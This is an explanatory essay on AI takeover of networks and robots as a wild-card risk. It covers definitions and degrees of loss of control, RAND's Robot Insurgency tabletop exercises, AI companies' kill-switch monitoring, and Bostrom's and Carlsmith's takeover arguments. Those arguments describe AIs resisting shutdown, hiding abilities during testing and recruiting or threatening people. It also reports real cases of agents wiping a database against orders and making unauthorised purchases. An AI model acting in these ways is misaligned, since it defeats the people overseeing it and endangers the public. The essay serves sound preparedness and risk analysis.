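# Superintelligence taking control of digital systems and robots as a wild-card scenario: how the risk is described and what organisations can do

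## What the scenario says and why it is called a wild card

In an AI takeover of digital systems and robots, an AI more capable than its overseers would gain control of computer networks and then of the machines attached to them, such as pumps, substations, vehicles and warehouse robots, and people could not regain control. No such takeover has happened. The worry is much older than the technology. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces it to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) notes that the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener shared it.

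### An improbable event with very large effects

Foresight writers, who think through possible futures for planners, call an event of this sort a wild card. The term comes from business planning. In 1992 the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the French consultancy BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future in California published *Wild Cards: A Multinational Perspective*, which defined a wild card as a fairly unlikely future development that would probably have a large effect on the conduct of business. The definition includes no probability threshold, which makes it awkward to apply to an event whose probability experts dispute.

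The American futurist John Petersen, founder of the Arlington Institute, used a stricter definition in *Wild Cards* (2001), a text he adapted from his book *Out of the Blue*. He gave a wild card four characteristics: it is global in scope and directly affects the human condition; it can disrupt, for better or worse; no single institution, group or person can control it; and it moves fast. Speed matters most, because Petersen is concerned with events that move too quickly for the social systems meant to deal with them. The crash of 1929 and the depression after it qualify, but the entry of large numbers of women into paid work in the 1950s does not, because although it surprised people and changed economies, it happened slowly enough for families and employers to adjust. His text lists artificial intelligence among the trends that could trigger a wild card, along with water scarcity, nanotechnology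 and contact with extraterrestrial life.

By those four tests, the AI takeover is global and disruptive almost by definition. Whether a single institution could control it depends on timing. The developer can switch the system off while it runs only on the developer's own servers, but no single company can do so once copies run elsewhere. Speed depends on the version of the scenario. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "decisive" loss of control, which is open and quick, from an "accumulative" one, in which threats and weaknesses build up until something sets them off. The quick version is a wild card in Petersen's sense, while a gradual loss of human influence is a trend, even if it ends badly.

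The line between the two is less clear than Petersen made it. The futurist Elina Hiltunen reviewed the examples in the literature and found that many so-called wild cards were gradual changes that people had failed to watch. Andy Hines of Houston Foresight agrees and adds that surprise is relative, since there may be no event that surprises everyone. His colleague Oliver Markley proposed credibility as a third criterion beside probability and impact. In the past cases Markley describes, such as global warming, experts believed in the event for a time while the mainstream had not heard of it or was not convinced. The AI takeover scenario fits this pattern fairly well, except that experts are split on it.

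A wild card also differs from a black swan, a term Nassim Taleb popularised in his 2007 book of that name, because planners can name a wild card beforehand. In Taleb's definition, a black swan lies outside ordinary expectation because nothing in the past convincingly points to it. Its impact is extreme, and afterwards people invent reasons why it was predictable. After 150 years of novels and papers on the subject, an AI takeover can hardly be a black swan to anyone who has read them, though the way it unfolded still could be.

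Planners use wild cards to stress-test plans that assume next year will resemble this one. They suppose the event happens and look for the part of the plan that fails first. Petersen's first rule is that this thinking is useful only if it is done before the event. He also expected solutions to become obvious once people knew enough. That is too hopeful for AI takeover, because the literature is large and the main technical problem, how to make an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend, remains open. But the exercise can help even if the event never happens. For example, a water company that asks how it would run for a week without trusting any computer on site also learns something useful about coping with ransomware.

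One common format is the tabletop exercise, in which participants work out together how they would respond to an invented crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on three such exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members.

### The basic terms, at a water works and on the pavement

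A water works and a delivery robot are two examples of cyber-physical systems, in which software directs physical actions. The water works has office computers for bills and e-mail, and separate controllers that run the pumps, open the valves and dose the chlorine. Those controllers are operational technology, the term for computers that run industrial plant. The robot is a wheeled box that carries parcels along the pavement on instructions from a company server. The water works may have staff who can turn a valve by hand, whereas the robot moves among strangers and the same software may steer thousands like it.

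Now the water company brings in an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser, code or a machine. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes agents as AI tools with the power to act on their own, which might supplement or replace human actors. The company's agent, which need not be brilliant, reads the sensors, orders chemicals and adjusts the pumps. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, though people dispute the exact definition. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly all of them, and there is no agreement that one exists. Writers disagree on whether the scenario requires a superintelligence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that some writers tie loss of control to superintelligence,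 while the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks only for a "sufficiently capable machine".

Suppose the company tells the agent to cut the electricity bill, and the agent does so by letting the water pressure drop at night in the streets on the hill. This is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Here the cause is a poor goal, because the company wanted the works run well and cheaply but mentioned only the bill. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from good training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a game-playing agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

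A misaligned agent becomes a rogue AI when it acts against the will of everyone responsible for it and resists correction. If a thief hijacks the delivery robot, the owner loses control of it, but the robot is not rogue in this sense because the thief controls it.

The protective terms differ in when they apply. Before anything goes wrong, the water company can leave an air gap around its pump controllers, meaning they have no network connection to the outside. If it needs some connection, it can use segmentation, which divides the network into zones with few, guarded links between them. It can also use confinement, which keeps the agent inside a closed environment from the start, such as a simulated water works. Containment comes afterwards and means stopping an AI that is already outside control from spreading and acting. Gruetzemacher aims containment at the things an AI needs to keep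 running: data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots. A circuit breaker belongs to both periods, since engineers install it in advance and it trips by itself when a limit is passed. The delivery robot that halts when it leaves its permitted streets has one. Gruetzemacher compares circuit breakers to the trading halt on a stock exchange and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor.

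### What counts as loss of control

The main definitions from 2025 and 2026 do not cover the same events. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, describes general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research institute RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, emphasises oversight that fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

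The European definition appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code that AI developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary and dates from 10 July 2025. In the chapter, loss of control covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The chapter also lists a model's ability to control physical systems and its access to critical infrastructure as sources of serious risk, so it applies to both the robot and the water works.

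A real case shows how widely these definitions differ. Stix and colleagues cite a coding AI that wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing, though people easily regained control.

| Definition | What people have lost | Condition on getting it back | Does the wiped database count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Anyone's control of the system | No clear path | No |
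| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anyone's control of the system | Extremely costly or impossible | No |
| Somani and colleagues | Adequate constraint by human oversight | None | Doubtful: the harm was not catastrophic |
| European Commission | Reliable power to direct, modify or shut down | None | Yes, if one reads it literally |

Stix and colleagues argue against reading the European text literally. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and the loss of one database does not. They seem right that such an event does not qualify by itself. Their argument is less conclusive about the developer's duty, because the definition covers *risks from* losing control, and a small failure can still be evidence of a risk that the developer has to assess.

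The 2026 edition of the safety report changes which cases count as loss of control. The 2025 wording depends on whether people can see a clear way to regain control during the crisis, while the 2026 wording depends on how much harm or effort recovery involves, which they may not know until it is over. Suppose an AI controls the pumps of two hundred water works, and the only sure remedy is to cut power to the whole region for a week. Because the remedy is clear, one could argue that control was never lost under the 2025 wording, but under the 2026 wording it plainly was. Now suppose an agent keeps restarting itself, and the engineers cannot work out why until the third day, when one of them finds a forgotten scheduled task and deletes it. For two days there was no clear way to regain control, but this was never loss of control under the 2026 wording because the fix took almost no effort.

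For planning, though, the difficulty of recovery is the better test, and Gruetzemacher bases his whole scheme on it. If recovery would be extremely difficult, an organisation needs a response plan. If recovery would be impossible, a response plan is useless, and the organisation has to change conditions beforehand so that recovery becomes possible, even if still very difficult. For example, if a hostile system took control of a water works that had no hand-operated valves, there might be no water, whereas staff with such valves would face weeks of hard labour.

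The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also limits the subject to *active* loss of control, where the AI's own behaviour undermines oversight, and leaves aside passive loss of control, where people rely on AI too much. Active loss of control can happen only if the AI has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them against human control, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that systems showed early signs of the capabilities, but not at the level required.

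Opportunity is the part a water company decides for itself. It depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent allowed only to read the chlorine sensors has much less opportunity than one also allowed to change the dose.

### Deviation, bounded loss, strict loss

Because the definitions range from minor, brief harm to human extinction, Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. They then ranked the scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

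- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to stop. Besides the wiped database, they cite OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something without asking after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. They do not count deviation as loss of control at all.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can end it, though perhaps at great cost. Eight of the twelve scenarios belong here. In one, "CyberChain Reaction", an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People pull the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.
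- **Strict loss of control** is total and permanent. The other four scenarios are here, and all of them end in human extinction.

In a strict takeover, people never regain control and humanity does not survive. Two hundred waterworks losing power for a week and then recovering would be a bounded case, and low water pressure on a hill is a deviation.

The line between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues reached this figure by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national event. The choice is debatable, because the same assessment set the threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure at $100 million, and a seized water works is more like such an attack than like a data breach. The twelve scenarios don't help decide between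 the two thresholds, since even the least costly causes about $30 billion of damage, some twenty times the $1.4 billion line.

The chart behind the scheme has a bigger weakness. Lacking separate data, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so both axes plot the same quantity. An AI that had hidden copies of itself on thousands of machines but done nothing else so far would be very persistent and not yet severe, and a dollar estimate would not show this. They call their boundaries intuitions rather than exact limits, and the boundaries are best treated that way. They also warn that it may be hard to identify when control was lost, and that one incident can cascade from one degree into the next, so a label given on the first day of an incident may be wrong within days.

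## RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises: officials face the scenario

In spring 2025 RAND began running a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of it. The players advise the US president during a deadly cyberattack, and they don't learn until a week into the crisis that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents also reach the controls of water and power systems.

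### Two hours, no preparation

Robot Insurgency is part of RAND's Day After AGI series of exercises. In these four runs, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that recommends action to the president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and the others took the remaining roles. They represented the interests of their assigned offices but did not have to imitate anyone who had held them.

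The exercise has two turns. In each, an expert briefs the players and answers their questions. The players then discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared and settle on advice for the president. The crisis develops between turns, usually for the worse. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also "backcast", working out what someone could have done beforehand to prevent the events or make them less severe.

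The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. RAND kept the format light so that it could repeat the exercise with many kinds of people. But this leaves players no time to check whether the measures they propose are feasible.

RAND sets the series 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that technology, politics and known weaknesses have barely changed, so they can't count on better defences than the country already has. The Robot Insurgency script was set even sooner, in late 2025 and early 2026.

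| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 seats went to people RAND classed as current or former officials, and only the fourth run consisted entirely of them. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues often attribute a point to players in "two exercises" without saying which two, so a reader can't tell whether it came from former deputy secretaries or from people early in their careers. Findings from all four runs are safer to attribute to officials, since the fourth group shared them.

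The officials came from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. RAND first looked for people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then for people from agencies that AGI might affect, and then for people who had shown an interest in AI or been recommended. A real Principals Committee would probably include several members who had never thought about the subject, so the players may have done better than it would.

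### Twenty-six dead in Los Angeles

The first turn opens with reports of a massive cyberattack on cyber-physical systems in the United States, including autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the country. According to a fictional intelligence assessment, similar attacks are under way around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The committee has to consider military options against suspected states, and whether to shut down digital systems to stop the attack from spreading.

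The committee meets again a week later in game time, now with confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through cyber-physical systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories, and they are undermining economies and armed forces. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

Smith and colleagues don't explain where the agents came from or how they got into so many different machines at once. A sceptic would want that explained first, but it hardly matters for the exercise, because the committee has to deal with the result either way.

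On the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, the second turn is at least a bounded loss of control and may be becoming a strict one. Many players thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. They concluded that any useful measures had to be in place before the crisis. Gruetzemacher's distinction between difficult and impossible recovery leads to the same conclusion.

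### The right response depends on the culprit

All four groups argued about who was responsible, particularly whether China was. They needed to know because the best response to one suspect would rule out the best response to another.

The players regarded an attack by China as an act of war, which would require the United States to respond assertively and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. If it guesses wrong about who is responsible, it may start a war with a country that is also under attack and lose the partner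 it needs most.

The players also wanted to know whether more attacks would come in the next few days. They said that uncertainty about this would push them towards more aggressive responses, including preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. This gave the committee a strong reason to act before it had identified the culprit, despite its strong reason to wait.

Besides establishing that an AI was responsible, players wanted to trace the agent to its origin or owner and find out whether the attack was intentional or accidental. A state that releases an agent on purpose calls for a different response from a company whose agent has escaped a test, although the engineers at the pumps might see exactly the same thing in both cases.

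Attribution predictably came up in every run, since the designers withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn and asked the players to discuss it. The conflict between the responses is a more informative finding because the players identified it themselves.

Some measures made sense whoever was behind the attack, and the players treated these as "no-regret" options:

- strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications;
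- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

The label means only that the measure does not depend on who the culprit is. The measure can still be disruptive. For example, isolating a data centre that turns out not to be compromised interrupts service for every customer who relies on it. The players recognised this problem in general terms and asked for estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and daily life. Defences and plans are easier to justify because an organisation can prepare them before an emergency.

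For a company, the no-regret list is probably the most useful part of the exercise, because companies don't have to make government decisions such as what to do about the Taiwan Strait. On the first day of an attack, a water company probably won't know whether criminals, a foreign state or an AI has got into its pump controllers. It can disconnect the controllers from the office network and send staff to turn the valves by hand in each case.

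### What the players found missing

In all four runs, the players wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected and disconnect infrastructure that the agents had not yet reached. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, what to disconnect first or how best to do it. Lacking a better guide, they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. The list was too broad, because they needed to know which plants and controllers to disconnect, who could do it, and what would stop working as a result.

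The players also doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of cyber-physical systems. They preferred to switch off only the riskiest ones. That requires an inventory of the machines in use and a stop mechanism that still works after an attacker has taken over the software. Some suggested building a physical switch into the machines. In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights, and asked whether so many companies could realistically cooperate.

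The government does not own most of these machines, so it has to cooperate with the companies that build, sell and deploy them, and the players wanted arrangements for doing so. Many robots are imported, so the arrangements would have to include foreign manufacturers, which could raise the attribution problem again. If some of the manufacturers are Chinese and China is a suspect, the US government would have to decide whether to trust a shutdown command sent from a Chinese firm's server.

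Another gap was rapid analysis. Players wanted specialists who could capture a copy of the AI, study what it could do, help trace it and develop countermeasures. Most people with those skills work for AI companies, and the players couldn't decide whether the government should build its own team or agree a partnership with the companies in advance. Either way, the specialists would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information, since the government can see little of what happens on them. In the second turn, the players also made the much more speculative request for some understanding of the agents' motives, partly so that they could try to communicate with them.

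The most general gap the players identified was the lack of a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, including robots. They said the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. In one run, the players noticed that their advice relied on coordinating with companies, allies and civil society over telecommunications networks that the agents had probably compromised. They asked for a separate, trusted means of communication.

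All four groups also wanted backup systems for infrastructure such as finance, food and health care, and a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up in advance. All four wanted a way to strike back at the agents, with ideas ranging from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In every run, at least some players expected that defenders would need their own AI and wanted a plan for developing it during an attack. Isolating data centres would make this harder, because the defenders' AI would have to run in one.

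Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and in both the players disagreed about what civilians should do. Some favoured a kind of civil defence, in which people might even destroy machines that could pose a danger. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for recovery and could escalate the damage. In both groups, the players agreed only that the government would need effective messages whichever policy it chose.

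Most of these wishes involve private firms. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) reach a similar view in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, which draws on interviews, a literature review and five other RAND-designed exercises. They argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, because private firms do most of the advanced research and many of the effects fall outside direct state control. Firms can start preparing without a national plan. A parcel company, for example, can record who can stop its robots, how to reach the manufacturer at night and how its managers will talk to one another if e-mail and mobile phones stop working.

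### What such a game can show

RAND bases the series on a prediction by Smith and colleagues, who expect US policy to develop mainly in response to crises because the effects of AGI are potentially large and very hard to foresee. If they are right, contingency plans are worth having even for events that nobody can describe well. Rich Girven, who works on the series at RAND, describes its aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

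The exercises do provide evidence about preparedness. If a committee of experienced officials looks for a list of what to disconnect and nobody knows of one, the country would probably be slow to disconnect anything. This is not proof, since another agency may have a list the players had never heard of. But that list would be of limited use in the first hours of a crisis if the people in charge didn't know about it.

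The exercises provide no evidence that such an attack is likely, or even feasible. The designers wrote the AI's success and the 26 deaths into the script, so neither is a finding. By the second turn, the agents have already done everything that critics of the scenario doubt they could do. Smith and colleagues chose loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how the risk might materialise.

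The runs also did not test whether any measure would work. The players asked for capabilities that they did not have, and the game ended there. In future runs, RAND may give players rapid attribution, better-protected infrastructure or prepared response plans to criticise. That would show whether officials know how to use them, but the designers would still decide how well each measure works in the story. Finding out whether a water works can run without its network, for example, requires disconnecting the network and checking whether the pumps keep running.

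RAND's lists also depend partly on interpretation. Notetakers recorded what the players asked for and what the discussion implied they would need, and RAND analysts then picked out the issues on which decisions had depended. RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who both also fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. The choice of scenario still deserves more suspicion than the gaps the exercises found, such as a missing list, because those gaps exist regardless of who funds the exercise.

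Comparing Robot Insurgency with other exercises in the series helps to show which responses are specific to the scenario and which are more general. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants on Viral Uplift, a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Those players gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning, much as the Robot Insurgency players asked for ways to switch off robots, which suggests that people tend to ask for protection against the disaster they are facing.

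The need for rapid analysis of AI threats seems to depend less on the plot. In another scenario, Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months and a US company claims to have reached it already. That premise includes no cyberattack, but according to Girven, players across six runs again wanted rapid threat analysis and a workable way of dealing with the leading AI companies. The exercises share a format and an institute, so this is not independent confirmation, but I would put these two needs ahead of most others on the list.

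### The AI companies' own exercises

The Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They expect a large cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet connections or even power and water. It could begin with a swarm of agents that escapes from a company's internal test environment, or with a person who finds a harmful use for models already on the market. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months.

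So far this resembles RAND's first turn, but the companies focus mostly on the politics that follow. The planners assume that Democrats will be stronger after the midterm elections and will move fast to shut down AI. They also expect Congress to struggle, because many members know little about the technology, a sudden slowdown in building data centres could hurt a fragile economy, and anyone can already download powerful open-weight models, which no law can recall. Curi reports that the work includes testing worst cases but is mainly about educating members of Congress. The executives see no chance of regulation passing now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

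The companies have an interest in that outcome, since some proposals would pause advanced AI development or ban superintelligence. That doesn't make the planning improper. A legislature acting in haste may well need technical advice, and RAND's players also wanted the AI companies' expertise. But lawmakers who receive the advice should know that the companies prepared it partly to protect their own business.

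There is also much less evidence about these exercises than about RAND's. Smith and colleagues published their design, the make-up of each group and what the players disagreed about. Curi names none of the planners and includes no script or results. OpenAI confirmed it runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

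The companies have also made technical preparations. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring alerts staff when an agent appears to be acting dangerously, and that responders must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI judged afterwards that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic uses AI to monitor AI, and has focused more on testing whether the monitors can detect sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically.

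These measures apply while the agent is still running somewhere its developer can pause it. In the second turn of RAND's exercise, the agents are already in other people's factories, and the committee needs the developer's specialists to explain what it is facing. Curi does not mention a government and an AI company rehearsing that conversation, though private exercises may well include it.

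## The argument that a superintelligence could take over

RAND's players entered the scenario after the AI had already reached the pumps and factories. The philosophical argument behind the scenario is meant to explain why an AI would do this and why people might fail to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Joseph Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, split it into six premises and assigned a probability to each in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, defend the most pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

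They agree that a capable AI with the wrong goals would have reason to gain power and avoid shutdown, and that it could succeed if it were much more capable than its opponents. Their views on how likely this is differ widely.

### Why most goals favour power

Bostrom begins by arguing that almost any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at finding means to ends, can go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Carlsmith illustrates it with a program built to lose at chess, which would not come to see that it ought to win if it were made more intelligent.

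The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that the same intermediate steps help achieve very different final goals. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable, and acquiring better technology and more resources. The water company's agent, for example, has instructions to cut the electricity bill. If the engineers shut it down, it can't cut the bill. If they rewrite its instructions, the bill may go up again, which would be a failure under the old instructions. More computing power would help it plan, and control of the local substation might help even more. The agent could take these steps without fear, ambition or hostility, as long as it plans well, considers such steps and has no other goal that outweighs them.

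Those conditions are open to dispute. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Carlsmith, who credits the point to the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that high intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice. The argument also depends on the goal's time horizon, because an agent whose task ends with tonight's pumping schedule has little use for a substation that it could seize only next month.

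Yudkowsky and Soares think developers have very little control over which goals an AI gets. Developers of modern AI adjust a network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line. The network can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the developers intended, like the game-playing agent that kept going to the coin's old spot. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would have goals that leave no room for people, and that everyone would die. Carlsmith accepts that training can produce unintended goals in this way, but is much less sure that developers would fail to correct them.

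### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom describes an AI takeover in four phases. In the first, the AI depends on human researchers to improve it. In the second, it becomes better at designing AI than they are and improves itself, also gaining skills such as strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and making money. In the third, it prepares in secret, cooperating and hiding the extent of its abilities because a weak system that shows its aims gets shut down. In the fourth, it is strong enough to act openly. People may then die in a direct attack, or because the AI covers the land they live on with power plants and factories.

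Bostrom calls the switch from cooperation to open conflict the treacherous turn. If he is right, good behaviour during testing is weak evidence about any system that can recognise a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises, lists situational awareness as a precondition, meaning that some systems would have to know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

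The argument depends mostly on the second phase, in which one system gets so far ahead that nobody can oppose it. Carlsmith's version does not require such a lead. He points out that no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still at the mercy of humans. Similarly, many misaligned systems of similar ability could leave people without power, even while competing with one another. But Carlsmith thinks a slower rise would help people by giving them more time to notice and respond.

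### From software to machines

Everything up to the third phase can happen inside computers. To control pumps, factories and land, an AI also needs something that can act on the physical world, and the three accounts differ on what that would be.

In the covert phase of Bostrom's scenario, the AI can hire people or deceive them into doing physical work for it, including laboratory work. With their help, it begins to build technology that will let it act without them. His main candidate is molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products with atomic precision. Engineers have built nothing close to the general-purpose version he describes, so his example of a quick strike depends on the AI inventing it in secret with human help.

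Carlsmith describes more ordinary routes. An AI could more easily control automated factories, vehicles and power grids than ones that need staff, and general-purpose robots would give it many more options. Where it needed people, it could pay them, make them promises, win them over or threaten them. It could buy, rent or steal computing power. But Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial" and describes several limits. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, large-scale manufacturing is hard to hide, and some scientific experiments take time however clever the scientist is. The usefulness of hacking skill depends on the defences at the time, which defenders may be strengthening with AI of their own.

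In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if governments secured the internet and the laboratories that make DNA to order, a superintelligence could get around such protections. It could start a religion and use its followers, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory, but they think it would most likely use a channel that nobody has thought of. They also argue that any channel through which it can do good lets it do harm. They therefore expect that even an enormous effort to harden the world would almost surely fail, and they think the realistic time to stop a superintelligence is before anyone builds one.

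The argument that an AI could act through unknown channels is hard to assess, because no list of defences could count against it. It has some force, since a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. But a grandmaster who starts without a queen may lose to a good club player, and an AI that exists only as software also starts at a disadvantage, without hands, laboratories or spare parts. How much that matters depends on how capable the AI is. Carlsmith warns against treating "better than human" as if it meant "arbitrarily capable", and for a water company the difference determines whether defences are worth paying for. Hand-operated valves may be no help against Bostrom's AI in its fourth phase, but they could help a great deal against one that is only better at hacking than the company's engineers are at stopping it.

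### Six probabilities and their product

Carlsmith's estimate covers the years up to 2070. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they accurately represent what they could achieve by gaining power over people. This is a lower standard than superintelligence, because they need not outperform people at everything. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

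| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far | Final result if this premise alone were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
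| 4. Some systems in use do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The last column shows how far the result depends on the third and fifth premises. If someone is sure that alignment will fail but accepts Carlsmith's other figures, the estimate rises to about 13%. If someone thinks that people would nearly always stop a misaligned AI after the first great disaster, and so cuts the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to 10%, the estimate falls from 5% to 1.3%.

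The fifth premise is the takeover itself, in which humans permanently lose power. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and some 700 times the threshold that Stix and colleagues set between a deviation and a bounded loss of control. It is still far short of a takeover, and Carlsmith thinks the world might well respond effectively at that point. He nonetheless gives the premise a 40% probability, because a world that had already let things go so far would be in a bad position to recover.

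In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. If only one of the original figures changed, the result would reach 10% only if the third or the fifth premise rose to about 78%. Smaller increases would be enough if several premises rose together. For instance, treating the first two premises as already settled gives 9.9% with no other change.

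Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on his estimate of about 5%. With low and high guesses for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He worries that splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the product, because people hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%. He again got about 5% from a version with three premises (65% × 35% × 20%), but this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. The true figure could also be higher because power-seeking AI might cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises is false. He also sees reasons it could be lower: he suspects that very specific stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and admits that most of the people he discusses this one with are already worried about it.

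The arithmetic is most useful for finding where people disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider the third and fifth premises almost certain, while most critics dispute one or both.

### Would the systems have such goals?

Carlsmith himself gives several reasons for doubt. Companies might get the useful work done with collections of specialised programs, none of which plans ahead or understands power. Developers might remove most power-seeking just by selecting hard against it during training. Testing should expose many faults before release. A system that fakes good behaviour to get into use must also meet a fairly specific combination of conditions. It has to care about being used, expect to gain from it, and escape detection.

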